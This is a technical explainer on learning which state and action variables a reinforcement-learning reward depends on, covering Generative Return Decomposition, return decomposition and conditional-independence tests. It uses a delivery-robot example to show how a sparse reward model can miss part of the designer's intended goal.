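# Learning which state and action variables a reward depends on, and whether a sparse reward model captures the intended goal

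## Rewards as functions of a few state and action variables

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a high total of a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from a formula that an engineer wrote or from a person who scores the results. It often depends on only a small part of the information the program receives. A robot's sensors may deliver dozens of readings while its reward uses two or three. Some systems try to learn which variables the reward depends on. They build a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and train on a learned reward that uses only the variables with an arrow to the reward. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, Generative Return Decomposition. A graph that correctly shows what the reward depends on can still leave out something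 the engineer wanted.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent, the program that acts, picks an action. A reward function assigns a number to the state and action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions given the state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often discounted so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

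Take a delivery robot that carries parcels down a corridor to a door. Its state consists of five variables: distance to the target, speed, battery charge, whether a vase in the corridor is intact, and the colour of the floor under its wheels. Its action is a pair of numbers, one command for each motor. The designer has coded the reward at each step as

reward = −distance − 0.1 × (command₁² + command₂²)

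so the robot loses a point for every metre that still separates it from the door, and a little more for driving its motors hard. Suppose the distance runs 3, 2, 1, 0 over four steps, with both commands at 1 for three steps and at 0 for the last. The rewards are −3.2, −2.2, −1.2 and 0. The return is −6.6, or about −6.15 with γ = 0.9. The designer would also mind finding the vase in pieces, but nothing in the formula refers to it.

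Many benchmarks use rewards that depend on only a few state and action variables. In the Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, a simulated two-jointed arm reaches for a target. The reward is the negative of the distance from fingertip to target, minus 0.1 times the sum of the two squared motor torques.

### Factored decision processes

An MDP is *factored* when its state is a list of variables and each variable's next value depends on only some of the others. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) give the example of a system administrator who looks after a ring of computers. If nobody reboots it, a working machine will still be working one step later with probability 0.95 if its upstream neighbour works, and 0.475 if the neighbour is down. No other machine directly affects it within the step, so four probabilities describe it, one for each combination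 of its own status and its neighbour's. Forty machines therefore need 160 probabilities, while a table over whole states would need an entry for each of about a trillion configurations.

The administrator earns money for each working machine, so the reward is also a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. This is not quite the structure that the causal-graph methods look for, because every machine affects the total pay and so has an arrow to the reward. The delivery robot's reward has the stronger property of depending on only one of its five state variables.

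### The graph and its masks

The left column of the robot's graph contains the five state variables and the two commands, and the right column contains the same five state variables one step later. The reward for the present step has its own node. An arrow runs from each variable on the left to whatever it directly affects. Suppose the tiles near the door are blue and the others grey, a low battery weakens the motors, and the robot is heavy enough to knock over a vase without slowing down. The graph then has the following arrows.

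| Variable | What directly affects its next value | Arrow to the reward? | Affects the reward now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | distance, speed | yes | yes |
| Speed | speed, battery, both commands | no | yes |
| Battery | battery, both commands | no | yes |
| Vase intact | vase, distance, speed | no | no |
| Floor colour | distance, speed | no | no |
| Command 1 | (the policy sets it) | yes | yes |
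| Command 2 | (the policy sets it) | yes | yes |

There are no arrows into the commands, because those would describe the policy and change whenever it did. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets a missing arrow from one variable to another as meaning that knowing the first is irrelevant to predicting the second variable's value at the next step.

Researchers store the part of the graph that concerns the reward as two masks, vectors of zeros and ones with one entry per variable. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

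r = g(Mₛ ⊙ s, Mₐ ⊙ a, ε)

Here s is the state, a is the action, Mₛ and Mₐ are their masks, g is the reward function and ε is random noise. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so g does not depend on any variable whose mask entry is zero. For the robot, Mₛ is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), Mₐ is (1, 1), g is the coded formula and there is no noise. Similar masks encode the arrows from states and actions to next states.

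The notation has become fairly standard. *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses it with a shift in the time index, and *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it almost unchanged. *CausalGDP* (2026) replaces the zeros and ones with values between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 indicates a strong influence.

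### Parents and ancestors

The robot's *reward parents*, the variables with a direct arrow to the reward, are distance and the two commands. Speed is not a parent, because changing it while the distance and commands stay fixed doesn't change the reward for this step. But a faster robot is nearer to the door one step later, and the reward for that step depends on distance. Speed is therefore a *reward ancestor*, a variable that affects the reward directly (as parents do) or through later states. Battery charge is also an ancestor, because it affects speed, which affects distance.

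Huang and colleagues give a recursive rule for finding the state variables in this set. A variable belongs if it has an arrow to the reward or to a variable that already belongs. For the robot, the rule adds distance, then speed, then battery. It stops there because the vase affects only its own future condition and the floor colour affects nothing.

Predicting the present reward requires only the parents, while choosing good actions requires the ancestors. A robot that ignored its battery could predict each reward perfectly and still run out of power halfway down the corridor. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) points out that the value function, the expected return from each state, in general depends on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward.

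Whether a variable is a parent also depends on which other variables are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. In *Reacher*, for example, the ten observations include the horizontal and vertical gaps between fingertip and target, and the distance term depends only on those two. Without them, the same term would depend on six others: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles and the target's two coordinates.

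The reward's parents also depend on when the distance is measured. Since version 5, *Reacher* has computed the distance after the arm moves instead of before. If arrows to the reward may start only from the present state and action, every variable that affects how the fingertip moves during the step becomes a parent, including the joint velocities. The delivery robot's reward uses the distance at the start of the step, so it has few parents.

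### The Markov condition and faithfulness

Learning a graph from data requires assumptions about how the graph's arrows relate to statistical patterns in the data. Zhang, Huang, Cao and their respective colleagues all make the same two assumptions.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, once a variable's parents are known, no other variable except its own effects gives further information about it. For example, blue tiles lie near the door, so in the robot's data a blue floor goes with a high reward. A program given only the floor colour could predict the reward fairly well, but the colour would add nothing if the program already had the distance and the commands.

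*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) defines *faithfulness*, the converse of the Markov condition, as the requirement that every independence in the data follow from the graph. The Markov condition alone allows two variables with an arrow between them to be statistically independent, which can happen when two effects cancel.

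Suppose the designer adds a penalty of one point per unit of speed to the robot's reward. An extra unit of speed at the current step brings the robot a metre nearer by the next step, which adds a point to the next reward. But the robot is still going one unit faster at that step, which subtracts a point. In data with random commands and a fixed starting distance, the present speed and the next reward would show no connection, although two chains of arrows join them. With a penalty of 0.9, the connection would reappear. Averin and colleagues show the same pattern in linear equations: if Y = αX + noise and Z = βY − αβX + noise, the two contributions of X to Z cancel exactly, so X and Z are independent even though X is a direct cause of Z.

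The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a theorem that in linear systems, the parameter values that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce it. The encyclopedia still classes faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than a truth about causation. Engineered systems may be less safe than the theorem suggests, because their parameters are not drawn at random. A car's cruise control, for example, opens the throttle on hills so that speed will not vary with the slope. With a finite amount of data, a near-cancellation can also look just like an exact one.

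Zhang and colleagues also assume that there are no unobserved confounders, hidden variables that affect two or more of the listed ones. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. A clinic gives one treatment to its oldest patients and another to everybody else, and age also affects recovery. With one choice of numbers, 40% of patients would recover if everybody received the first treatment, and 20% if everybody received the second. Records that omit age show recovery rates of 0% for the first and 25% for the second, so the worse treatment looks better.

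### Why engineers want few parents

The word *sparse* has two senses in this literature, and Zhang and colleagues use both. It can describe a graph with few arrows or a reward that rarely arrives. The robot's coded reward arrives at every step, so only its graph is sparse. If the designer instead gave the robot one reward at the end of the day, computed from all five state variables, the reward would be sparse but its graph would not be. Generative Return Decomposition searches for a sparse graph behind rewards that arrive late or rarely.

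One reason for having few arrows is to save data. If each of the robot's seven variables took ten possible values, a table of rewards over all seven would have ten million entries, while a table over the three parents would have a thousand. Neural networks do not fill in tables, so the real saving is smaller and harder to calculate, but Huang and colleagues make a similar argument that redundant state variables may require more samples and more complex models. Cao and colleagues give the resources needed to gather experience as their main reason for learning the graph.

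A reward model with few arrows should also be robust to changes that are irrelevant to the task. If the building's owner retiles the corridor, a model with no arrow from floor colour gives the same rewards as before. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, cite the sensitivity of robots' decisions to irrelevant factors as one problem that causal methods could help with.

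The last advantage of using few variables is that people can read a short list. Huang and colleagues give the example of a person waiting to cross a street. The camera image is large, but the decision depends on the traffic light, which a single binary variable can represent. A person who looked over the delivery robot's state mask would find four zeros, including one for the vase. Like the zero for floor colour, it shows that the coded reward does not depend on that variable, but not whether anybody cares about the vase.

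### Goal, signal, model and policy

People use "the goal" and "the reward" loosely for at least four things, and for the delivery robot all four can differ.

- The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the robot to bring about, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Here it is a parcel at the door and a vase in one piece.
- The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that the robot actually gets, −3.2, −2.2 and so on. As WalkingLabs' *reward design*, a page from an online course, points out, the training algorithm has access to these numbers and not to the intention behind them.
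- The *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the signal from the state and the action. It can be wrong about the signal. If every door in the training data had blue tiles around it, a model that relied on floor colour instead of distance might predict tolerably well until the robot came to a door with grey ones.
- What the trained policy *in fact pursues* is the outcome that its behaviour tends towards, including in situations that training did not cover. Even with a flawless reward model, a policy could pick up the habit of heading for blue tiles, since in training that would have earned much the same return.

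Each of these gaps takes different evidence to detect. An engineer can compare the reward model with the reward signal on fresh data, and can put the robot in a retiled corridor to see where it goes. The comparison on fresh data will never reveal that the model omits the vase, because a model with a zero for the vase matches the reward signal perfectly. Only someone who knows what the designer wanted can notice that omission.

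## Learning the graph and the reward together from total returns

If the delivery robot's designer recorded a reward at every step, finding the reward parents would be a fairly ordinary regression problem of predicting the reward from the seven variables and seeing which ones help. Many tasks provide much less information. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the example of molecule design, where chemists can evaluate the target property only after the whole sequence of modifications. If the delivery robot were rewarded this way, it would get nothing for three steps and then −6.6, with no indication of which steps or variables lowered the total.

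### Splitting a return into steps

*Return decomposition* splits an episode's return into a predicted reward for each step, and the policy then trains on the predictions. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *RUDDER*. They proved that the number of updates needed by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each value estimate using the next one, grows exponentially with the delay in rewards. Their system trains a recurrent neural network to forecast the final return at every step, and rewards the agent with the change in the forecast. An action that raises the forecast from −8 to −7 immediately gets a reward of +1. The optimal policies stay the same as long as every episode keeps its total. Ren and colleagues use a simpler model, a function of the current state and action whose outputs over an episode should add up to the return. Summing over 1,000 steps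 for every update takes a lot of computation, so their method, randomized return decomposition, draws 64 steps at random and scales up their sum.

Different reward models can match the same total return. In the robot's four-step episode, the distances add up to 6, and so do the squared commands. A model that subtracts 1 point per metre and 0.1 per unit of squared command gives the correct return of −6.6. A model that subtracts 0.1 per metre and 1 per unit of squared command also gives −6.6, but a policy trained on it would keep the robot still to avoid using the motors. A second episode can distinguish the two models. If the robot starts 4 metres away and rolls the first metre with its motors off, the distances add up to 10 and the squared commands still add up to 6. The return is −10.6, which only the first model reproduces.

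Real tasks have far more than two unknowns. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer returns than steps. Drawing random steps helps because it in effect penalizes predicted rewards that vary a lot within an episode. In most of their tasks, the method did better with this penalty than with it subtracted out.

RUDDER's rewards would also have a different graph from the one in the previous section. In the ideal redistribution described by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, each step's reward is the change in expected return, and the robot's expected return depends on its battery charge. A graph for those rewards would therefore need arrows from ancestors of the original reward that are not its parents. Generative Return Decomposition (GRD) is designed to recover the original reward for each step, so its reward masks should keep only that reward's parents.

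### Three equations and five groups of edges

GRD starts from a model of how an episode produces its return:

next value of state variable i = f(Mₛᵢ ⊙ s, Mₐᵢ ⊙ a, εᵢ)

r = g(Mₛ ⊙ s, Mₐ ⊙ a, ε)

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

The middle line is the reward equation from the previous section. The first line has the same form, with a separate pair of masks for each state variable. The last line adds up the rewards from the T steps to give the return R. The data contain the states, the actions and R, but not the individual rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, an unlimited amount of such data uniquely determines the masks and both functions. They set γ to 1 in their experiments, so R is a plain sum there.

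Each mask entry represents one possible edge. GRD divides the edges into five groups and gives each group its own sparsity penalty. The table lists the number of possible edges in each group for the delivery robot and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions.

| Group of edges | Possible edges, delivery robot | Possible edges, Ant | Penalty weight λ, Ant |
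|---|---|---|---|
| State to reward | 5 | 111 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Action to reward | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| State variable to a different state variable | 20 | 12,210 | 10⁻⁷ |
| State variable to itself | 5 | 111 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Action to state | 10 | 888 | 10⁻⁸ |

GRD stores two adjustable scores for every possible edge, one for "edge" and one for "no edge". The probability of the edge is

P = exp(edge score) / (exp(edge score) + exp(no-edge score))

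so scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of about 0.73. During training, GRD draws each mask entry at random with this probability. An edge at 0.73 is present in roughly 73 of every 100 draws, which gives the system experience of fitting the data both with and without it. Ordinary random draws would block gradient descent, because a small change in a score usually leaves the drawn zero or one unchanged. GRD uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to both scores, picks the larger, and computes the gradient from a smooth approximation to that choice. When GRD needs a definite graph, to calculate rewards for the policy, it stops drawing and keeps an edge whenever the edge score is at least as high as the no-edge score.

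GRD approximates g and f with two neural networks. The reward network multiplies the state and action by their masks, passes the result through two hidden layers of 256 units, and outputs one number. The dynamics network outputs a probability distribution over the next value of each state variable, built from three bell curves. GRD uses the dynamics network only to help train the edges among the state variables, which it needs to choose the policy's inputs, and never to simulate episodes.

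### The losses

Three terms make up the training loss for the graph and the two networks.

- The *reward loss* is the squared difference between an episode's return and the sum of its predicted rewards.
- The *dynamics loss* is the negative log-probability that the dynamics network gave to the values that actually came next.
- The *sparsity penalty* adds up log P over the edges, multiplied by the weight λ for the group. Log P falls as P falls, so minimising the loss pushes edges out of the graph.

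Because of the logarithm, the penalty's slope with respect to an edge score is λ(1 − P), where P is the edge's probability. The slope is 0.9λ at a probability of 0.1 but only 0.01λ at 0.99, so the penalty acts mainly on edges that already have a low probability.

None of these terms compares a predicted step reward with a true one, so training can correct the individual rewards only through the totals of many different episodes.

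### One pass with the delivery robot

Suppose the designer reports only the total of −6.6. Let the floor be blue on the last two steps, and suppose that training so far has produced this reward model:

predicted reward = −0.8 × distance − 0.2 × (command₁² + command₂²) + 0.3 if the floor is blue

A real run would use a neural network here, but a formula makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The first sampled masks keep distance, floor colour and both commands.

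| Step | Distance | Sum of squared commands | Floor | Predicted reward | True reward (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | grey | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | grey | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | blue | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | blue | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | | −5.4 | −6.6 |

The predicted total is 1.2 too high, so the reward loss is 1.44. GRD first updates the reward model. With a step size of 0.005, gradient descent changes the coefficient for distance from −0.8 to −0.872, the one for the commands from −0.2 to −0.272, and the one for blue floor from 0.3 to 0.276. The predicted total falls to about −6.31, closer to the actual total. But the coefficient for the commands moves away from its true value of −0.1, because this episode's total return combines the penalties for distance and for the motor commands without showing how large each one is. Correcting that coefficient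 will require returns from other episodes.

GRD also learns the dynamics from single transitions, such as the move from 3 metres to 2, drawing masks for predicting each variable's next value. Suppose the dynamics network assigns a probability density of 0.8 to the correct next distance when it has the robot's speed, and 0.4 when it doesn't. The loss is then 0.22 with the edge from speed to distance and 0.92 without it, so training raises the score for that edge.

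GRD then updates the edge scores using all three losses. Floor colour contributes 0.55 to a predicted total that is still 0.29 too high, so reducing its mask entry would reduce the error. Suppose its edge and no-edge scores were both 0 and the update moves them to −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of the edge falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, but the no-edge score is now higher, so floor colour drops out of the definite graph. Distance and the commands contribute negative amounts, which lower the total, so their edge scores rise.

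Finally, GRD updates the policy. It recalculates the rewards of the sampled transitions with the definite graph and the updated model. Step 3 now gets −0.872 − 0.544, or about −1.42, compared with a true reward of −1.2. *Soft actor-critic*, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains on these recalculated rewards instead of the delayed reward. Its critic estimates the return from each state and action, and its actor shifts towards actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness.

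In the real system, each pass uses 4 whole episodes for the reward loss and 256 single transitions for the dynamics and the policy. The simulated robot takes 100 steps, GRD runs 100 training batches on its stored experience, and the cycle repeats. Because everything trains at once, Zhang and colleagues don't need to collect a separate, varied dataset for learning the graph. But the policy then determines which episodes are available for learning the graph. If an early reward model gives distance too little weight, the robot might hardly move, and its episodes would then contain little evidence about distance.

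### Results on eight simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid, Swimmer, Hopper, HumanoidStandup and Reacher. They withheld the usual step rewards and gave the agent their sum at the end of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. The baselines were two versions of randomized return decomposition, with and without the sampling penalty, and IRCR, which spreads an episode's return evenly over its steps. Each method ran with five random seeds. They left out RUDDER because the baselines had already outperformed it.

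GRD had the highest average return on all eight tasks. It reached about 15,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best baseline, and about 6,500 on Ant, compared with 6,000. On HumanoidStandup, which has 376 state dimensions, it finished at about 230,000. It also stayed ahead on HalfCheetah when Zhang and colleagues replaced soft actor-critic with DDPG or TD3. On three robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, MetaWorld, its success rates were similar to or higher than those of randomized return decomposition.

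An 8% lead on Ant with five seeds would be weak evidence by itself, but GRD's lead is consistent across eight tasks. The version of randomized return decomposition without the penalty minimises the same squared error as GRD's reward loss, so the masks are the most obvious explanation for the difference between the two. But some of GRD's lead may come from extra tuning, because its five penalty weights vary from task to task, while Ren and colleagues used one configuration everywhere and Zhang and colleagues kept the baseline's original settings.

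### The learned graph for Ant

Ant is a convenient test of the learned graph because 84 of its 111 state dimensions are unused in the task. After 10,000 steps, GRD already assigned low probability to about 75% of the edges from state to reward, 70% of those from actions to next states, and 98% of those between state variables. The probabilities became more clear-cut with further training. By the end, the unused dimensions had almost no outgoing edges. A few edges still ran from used dimensions to unused ones, but these were harmless because the unused dimensions had no path to the reward.

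Ignoring an unused dimension is easier than ignoring the delivery robot's floor colour. An unused dimension doesn't help the model predict the reward, whereas floor colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the reward quite well in the training data but has no effect on it. The Ant result shows that GRD can discard unused dimensions, but it doesn't show what GRD would do with a spurious feature.

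All eight edges from Ant's actions to the reward remained in the learned graph. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fits the task's reward, which includes a control cost equal to the sum of the squared actions. But the penalty weight for those edges was zero in Ant, as the table above shows, so the loss did not encourage their removal. Swimmer is slightly more informative because its action edges also remained, despite a tiny penalty weight of 10⁻⁹. Every edge from Swimmer's state to its reward remained too. Zhang and colleagues had no true graph to check this against, but suggest that any movement of the robot's front tip or its two joints could affect its position and hence the reward.

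They also plotted the predicted and true rewards for each step of some Ant episodes, using a model trained for a million steps. The two curves rise and fall together. This is probably the most direct evidence that GRD recovers step rewards from totals, although the plots cover only one task.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Zhang and colleagues list four limits. The reward function must stay fixed. If the designer doubled the penalty for motor use halfway through training, the stored episodes would mix two rewards and no single g would fit both. The graph must also stay fixed. There must be no hidden confounders, such as an unrecorded slope in the corridor that affects both speed and battery drain. Finally, the agent must observe the full state. If a robot had no distance sensor, the reward loss would favour an edge from floor colour, the best remaining clue to the door's distance.

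The equation for R also holds only if the return is a sum over steps. Ren and colleagues mention distance run, time taken and number of products made as quantities that add up this way. If a customer instead scores a delivery by the worst jolt to the parcel, no assignment of rewards to separate states and actions will, in general, sum to that score.

### Choosing variables or constructing them

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticise GRD most directly, in *Latent Reward*. They credit GRD for the insight that irrelevant inputs make rewards harder to learn, but object that it only picks out state elements. People judge performance by measures such as cost, efficiency and stability, which often combine many sensor readings. Their system, LaRe, asks a language model (GPT-4o, from 2024) to write a short program that turns the state and action into a handful of such measures. The language model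 drafts several versions and combines them into a better one. LaRe then runs the code on sample states and returns any errors to the language model for correction. This check raised the share of programs that ran from at most 40% to 100% on each of four tasks. A small network then learns to turn the measures into rewards, using the same sum-matching loss as before.

On HalfCheetah, LaRe's roughly five measures had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true reward, compared with 0.22 for the 17 raw state dimensions. On HumanoidStandup, the averages were 0.49 and 0.20. This comparison doesn't quite test the objection to GRD, because a mask would also raise the average by dropping the least relevant dimensions, and the main experiments did not include GRD as a baseline. GRD's reward network can also compute combinations of the variables it keeps. So the disagreement seems to be about how much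 a system should have to learn from total returns alone, and whether a person can interpret the result.

In some tasks, agents trained with LaRe matched or beat agents trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to measures that the true reward lacks. For HumanoidStandup, the language model included a measure of stability, which the benchmark's reward formula omits but which fits the task description of standing up and keeping balance. GRD could not add such a measure because its only evidence about the reward is the returns.

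### Correlated rewards

In a different line of work, Xiao and Jiao (2025) criticized existing methods for treating step rewards as independent in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*. The method's final form, in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), models the reward function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Xiao and Yu found a significant correlation between the rewards of consecutive steps in several tasks, including HalfCheetah with random actions.

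For each step, the method computes a target by subtracting the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the return. In the robot's first pass, the predictions were −2.8, −2.0, −0.9 and 0.3 and their total was 1.2 too high, so each target is 1.2 below its prediction, at −4.0, −3.2, −2.1 and −0.9. Xiao and Yu prove that if the model treats the steps as unrelated and noise-free, fitting these targets amounts to minimizing the usual squared error on the total. If the model treats similar steps as related, an error at one also affects the corrections to the others.

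This may not contradict GRD. GRD's equations assume independent noise at each step but allow the rewards themselves to be correlated, which they would be because consecutive states resemble each other. Xiao and Yu's method outperformed randomized return decomposition on four MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, but they describe GRD without comparing against it. Their method has no masks and measures similarity across all state and action dimensions together, so it doesn't identify which variables affect the reward.

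### Explaining outcomes by earlier events

Return decomposition has since been used outside simulated robotics. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER's redistribution to the written reasoning of language models, where the only reward is for a correct final answer. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) divides a weekly reward among the week's twelve decisions by fitting a reward for each so that they add up to the weekly total, much as GRD does with an episode's return.

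*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, October 2026) replaces the sum-matching regression with explanations from a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a record of the episode and identifies the earlier events that best explain each outcome, with a weight for each. A simple procedure then moves the reward to those events without changing its total. The process can be repeated to move reward from an event to whatever explains it. In one episode of the survival game Crafter, the agent ends with 4 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round moves the points to those three achievements. The second moves some of them to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had earned nothing themselves but made the later achievements possible.

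With Crafter episodes of up to 150 steps, this method and LaRe performed about equally. At 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as LaRe. Corcoll and colleagues note that the explanations don't depend on the reward function, so an engineer can reuse the explanations after changing the reward for an outcome. GRD's reward masks do depend on the reward function, since a new reward may have new parents. However, each explanation covers events in one episode, and together they don't show which variables the reward depends on in general. Their quality also depends on the language model's prior knowledge of things like wood and pickaxes.

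*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) stays closer to causal graphs and uses no language model for its main experiment. In the task, adapted from an example in the RUDDER paper, an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether the decision was worthwhile. The method counts how often each part of the state changes under each of the two actions, and applies a standard statistical test to the difference. This identifies edges from actions to state variables, the last of GRD's five groups. The method then averages the returns that followed each decision. Over 20 seeds, it took about 1,500 episodes on average to reach roughly 95% correct decisions, compared with about 3,300 for RUDDER, and it recovered the task's true structure every time. Counting is feasible here because the watch task has only a few state variables and two actions.

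## Testing each variable for an effect on the reward

GRD receives only total returns, so it searches for the reward's parents and splits up the return at the same time. If the delivery robot received its rewards of −3.2, −2.2, −1.2 and 0 step by step, an engineer could skip the splitting and check each variable separately for an arrow to the reward. A variable has such an arrow if and only if it still carries information about the reward once all the other variables are known.

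Cao and colleagues prove both halves of this rule. They use the Markov condition for variables without an arrow to the reward, such as floor colour, because every path from these variables to the reward passes through one of the reward's parents, and the test holds all the other parents fixed. They use faithfulness for variables with an arrow, such as distance.

General-purpose discovery algorithms often have to test the same two variables many times, each time holding a different set of other variables fixed. The reward cannot affect the state and action that produced it, so one test per variable is enough here, or seven tests for the robot. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for arrows from variables at one step to variables at the next, and built a system called Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) around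 it.

### Predicting the reward with and without a variable

Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, extends CDL's test to the reward. The test uses *conditional mutual information* (CMI), the average amount by which one variable improves the prediction of another when all the remaining variables are already available. For state variable j,

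CMIⱼ = E[ log ( p(r | x) / p(r | x without j) ) ]

x stands for all the state variables and the action, and E is the average over the data. If variable j adds no information about the reward, the two probabilities are equal and the CMI is zero. CBM draws an arrow from j to the reward when the CMI is at least a threshold ε.

Computing this directly would take one model with all the variables and one more for each variable left out, which is 112 models for Ant's 111 state dimensions. CBM instead trains a single network that multiplies its inputs by a mask. Some of the training uses a mask of all ones, and some uses a mask with a zero for one variable, so the same network learns to make both kinds of prediction. GRD adjusts its masks during training, whereas CBM sets these masks by hand and learns only the network. CDL also computes its CMI on data held back from training. This is sensible because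 a flexible network can use an irrelevant variable to memorise noise, which would look like information on the training data.

CBM tests only state variables, but the test would also work for actions, such as the robot's motor commands. Suppose the reward arrives with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the first command varies evenly between −1 and 1. The command's penalty, 0.1 × command², has a variance of about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for the noise. In a model without the command, both count as noise, so the CMI is about ½ × ln(0.0109 / 0.01), or 0.043. If ε is 0.02, the value that Wang and colleagues (2024) use for arrows between state variables, the command counts as a parent. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 0.2, the CMI falls to about 0.011 and the command no longer counts, although the reward still depends on it in the same way.

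For roughly bell-shaped errors, a threshold of 0.02 removes any variable that cuts the variance of the prediction error by less than about 4%. Without noise, the CMI of a continuous parent is infinite in theory, and the estimate depends on how narrow a distribution the network can predict.

### Effects that rarely show

Because the CMI is an average over the collected data, a strong effect that rarely occurs can fall below the threshold. In CBM's Stack task, a robot arm must stack a movable block on a fixed one. The reward includes a term for the horizontal gap between the blocks, but only while the movable block is off the table. Until the policy learns to lift the block, the fixed block's position doesn't affect any recorded reward, so no test could detect that the reward depends on it. Suppose the arm later lifts the block in 1% of steps, and in those steps the fixed block's position contributes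 one unit of information. The average is then 0.01, half the 0.02 threshold.

CBM repeats its tests as the policy trains, and Wang and colleagues (2024) expect exploration to expose the necessary relationships gradually. CDL instead rewards its data-collecting policy for reaching situations where a model with all the variables predicts better than one restricted to the current graph. In a simulated table-top task, this gave a graph with 90.2% of its edges right, compared with 89.1% for a policy that chose manoeuvres at random.

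### How well the tests recover known graphs

On the same table-top task, masks trained jointly under a sparsity penalty, as in GRD, got 84.4% of the 552 possible edges right, compared with 90.2% for CDL. That is about 86 mistakes against 54. Wang and colleagues (2022) had searched for the penalty weight that gave the most accurate graph, which gave the penalised masks an advantage. In three simpler environments with coloured objects, both methods were at least 97% accurate. However, all of these edges describe how states change. CDL predicts reward with an ordinary network, and nobody tested that network's inputs one at a time.

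CBM tests the reward's inputs, but its accuracy figures mostly don't measure that step. On Stack, for example, CBM correctly classified 95.7% of the state variables as needed or not needed, but Wang and colleagues (2024) supplied the true reward arrows for this experiment "to avoid the interference from reward learning". They checked the learned reward arrows only in a set of diagrams for Stack, in which CBM kept exactly the variables that the task needs.

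The diagrams still provide some evidence, because they show that CBM rejected the 20 distractor variables the researchers had added to the state. Each distractor was a random mixture of the robot's action commands, so it can vary with the arm's movements and hence with the reward, which makes it harder to reject than Ant's unused dimensions. But the diagrams show all of the reward's ancestors, and that set can be right even if the parents are wrong. In Stack, for example, the gripper's position has its own arrow to the reward and also affects where the movable block goes. It would therefore stay in the set even if the reward test had missed that arrow.

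### Linear weights from DirectLiNGAM

Causal Information Prioritization (CIP), from Cao and colleagues, runs an existing algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, on samples of 10,000 recorded steps instead of estimating CMI. One fit relates the states to the reward and gives each state variable a weight. CIP treats a variable as irrelevant if its weight is below a fixed threshold θ. (The threshold presumably applies to the weight's absolute value, because the printed formula, taken literally, would discard the robot's distance, which has a weight of −1.) A second fit adds the actions and gives each action dimension a weight.

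*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) is an algorithm for working out the causal order of variables from observations alone. It assumes that all effects are linear, that there are no cycles or hidden confounders, and that each variable's noise is independent and does not follow a Gaussian distribution (the usual bell curve). It does not require faithfulness.

The requirement about noise makes it possible to tell which way an arrow points. Suppose X and a noise term N are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X leaves an error of N, which is independent of X. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves an error of (X − N)/2. This error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, because when Y is 2, X and N must both be 1 and the error must be 0, but when Y is 0, the error can be anything from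 −1 to 1. So the error is independent of the predictor only in the true direction, from X to Y. If X and N were Gaussian, it would be independent in both directions, and we could not tell from the data which variable was the cause.

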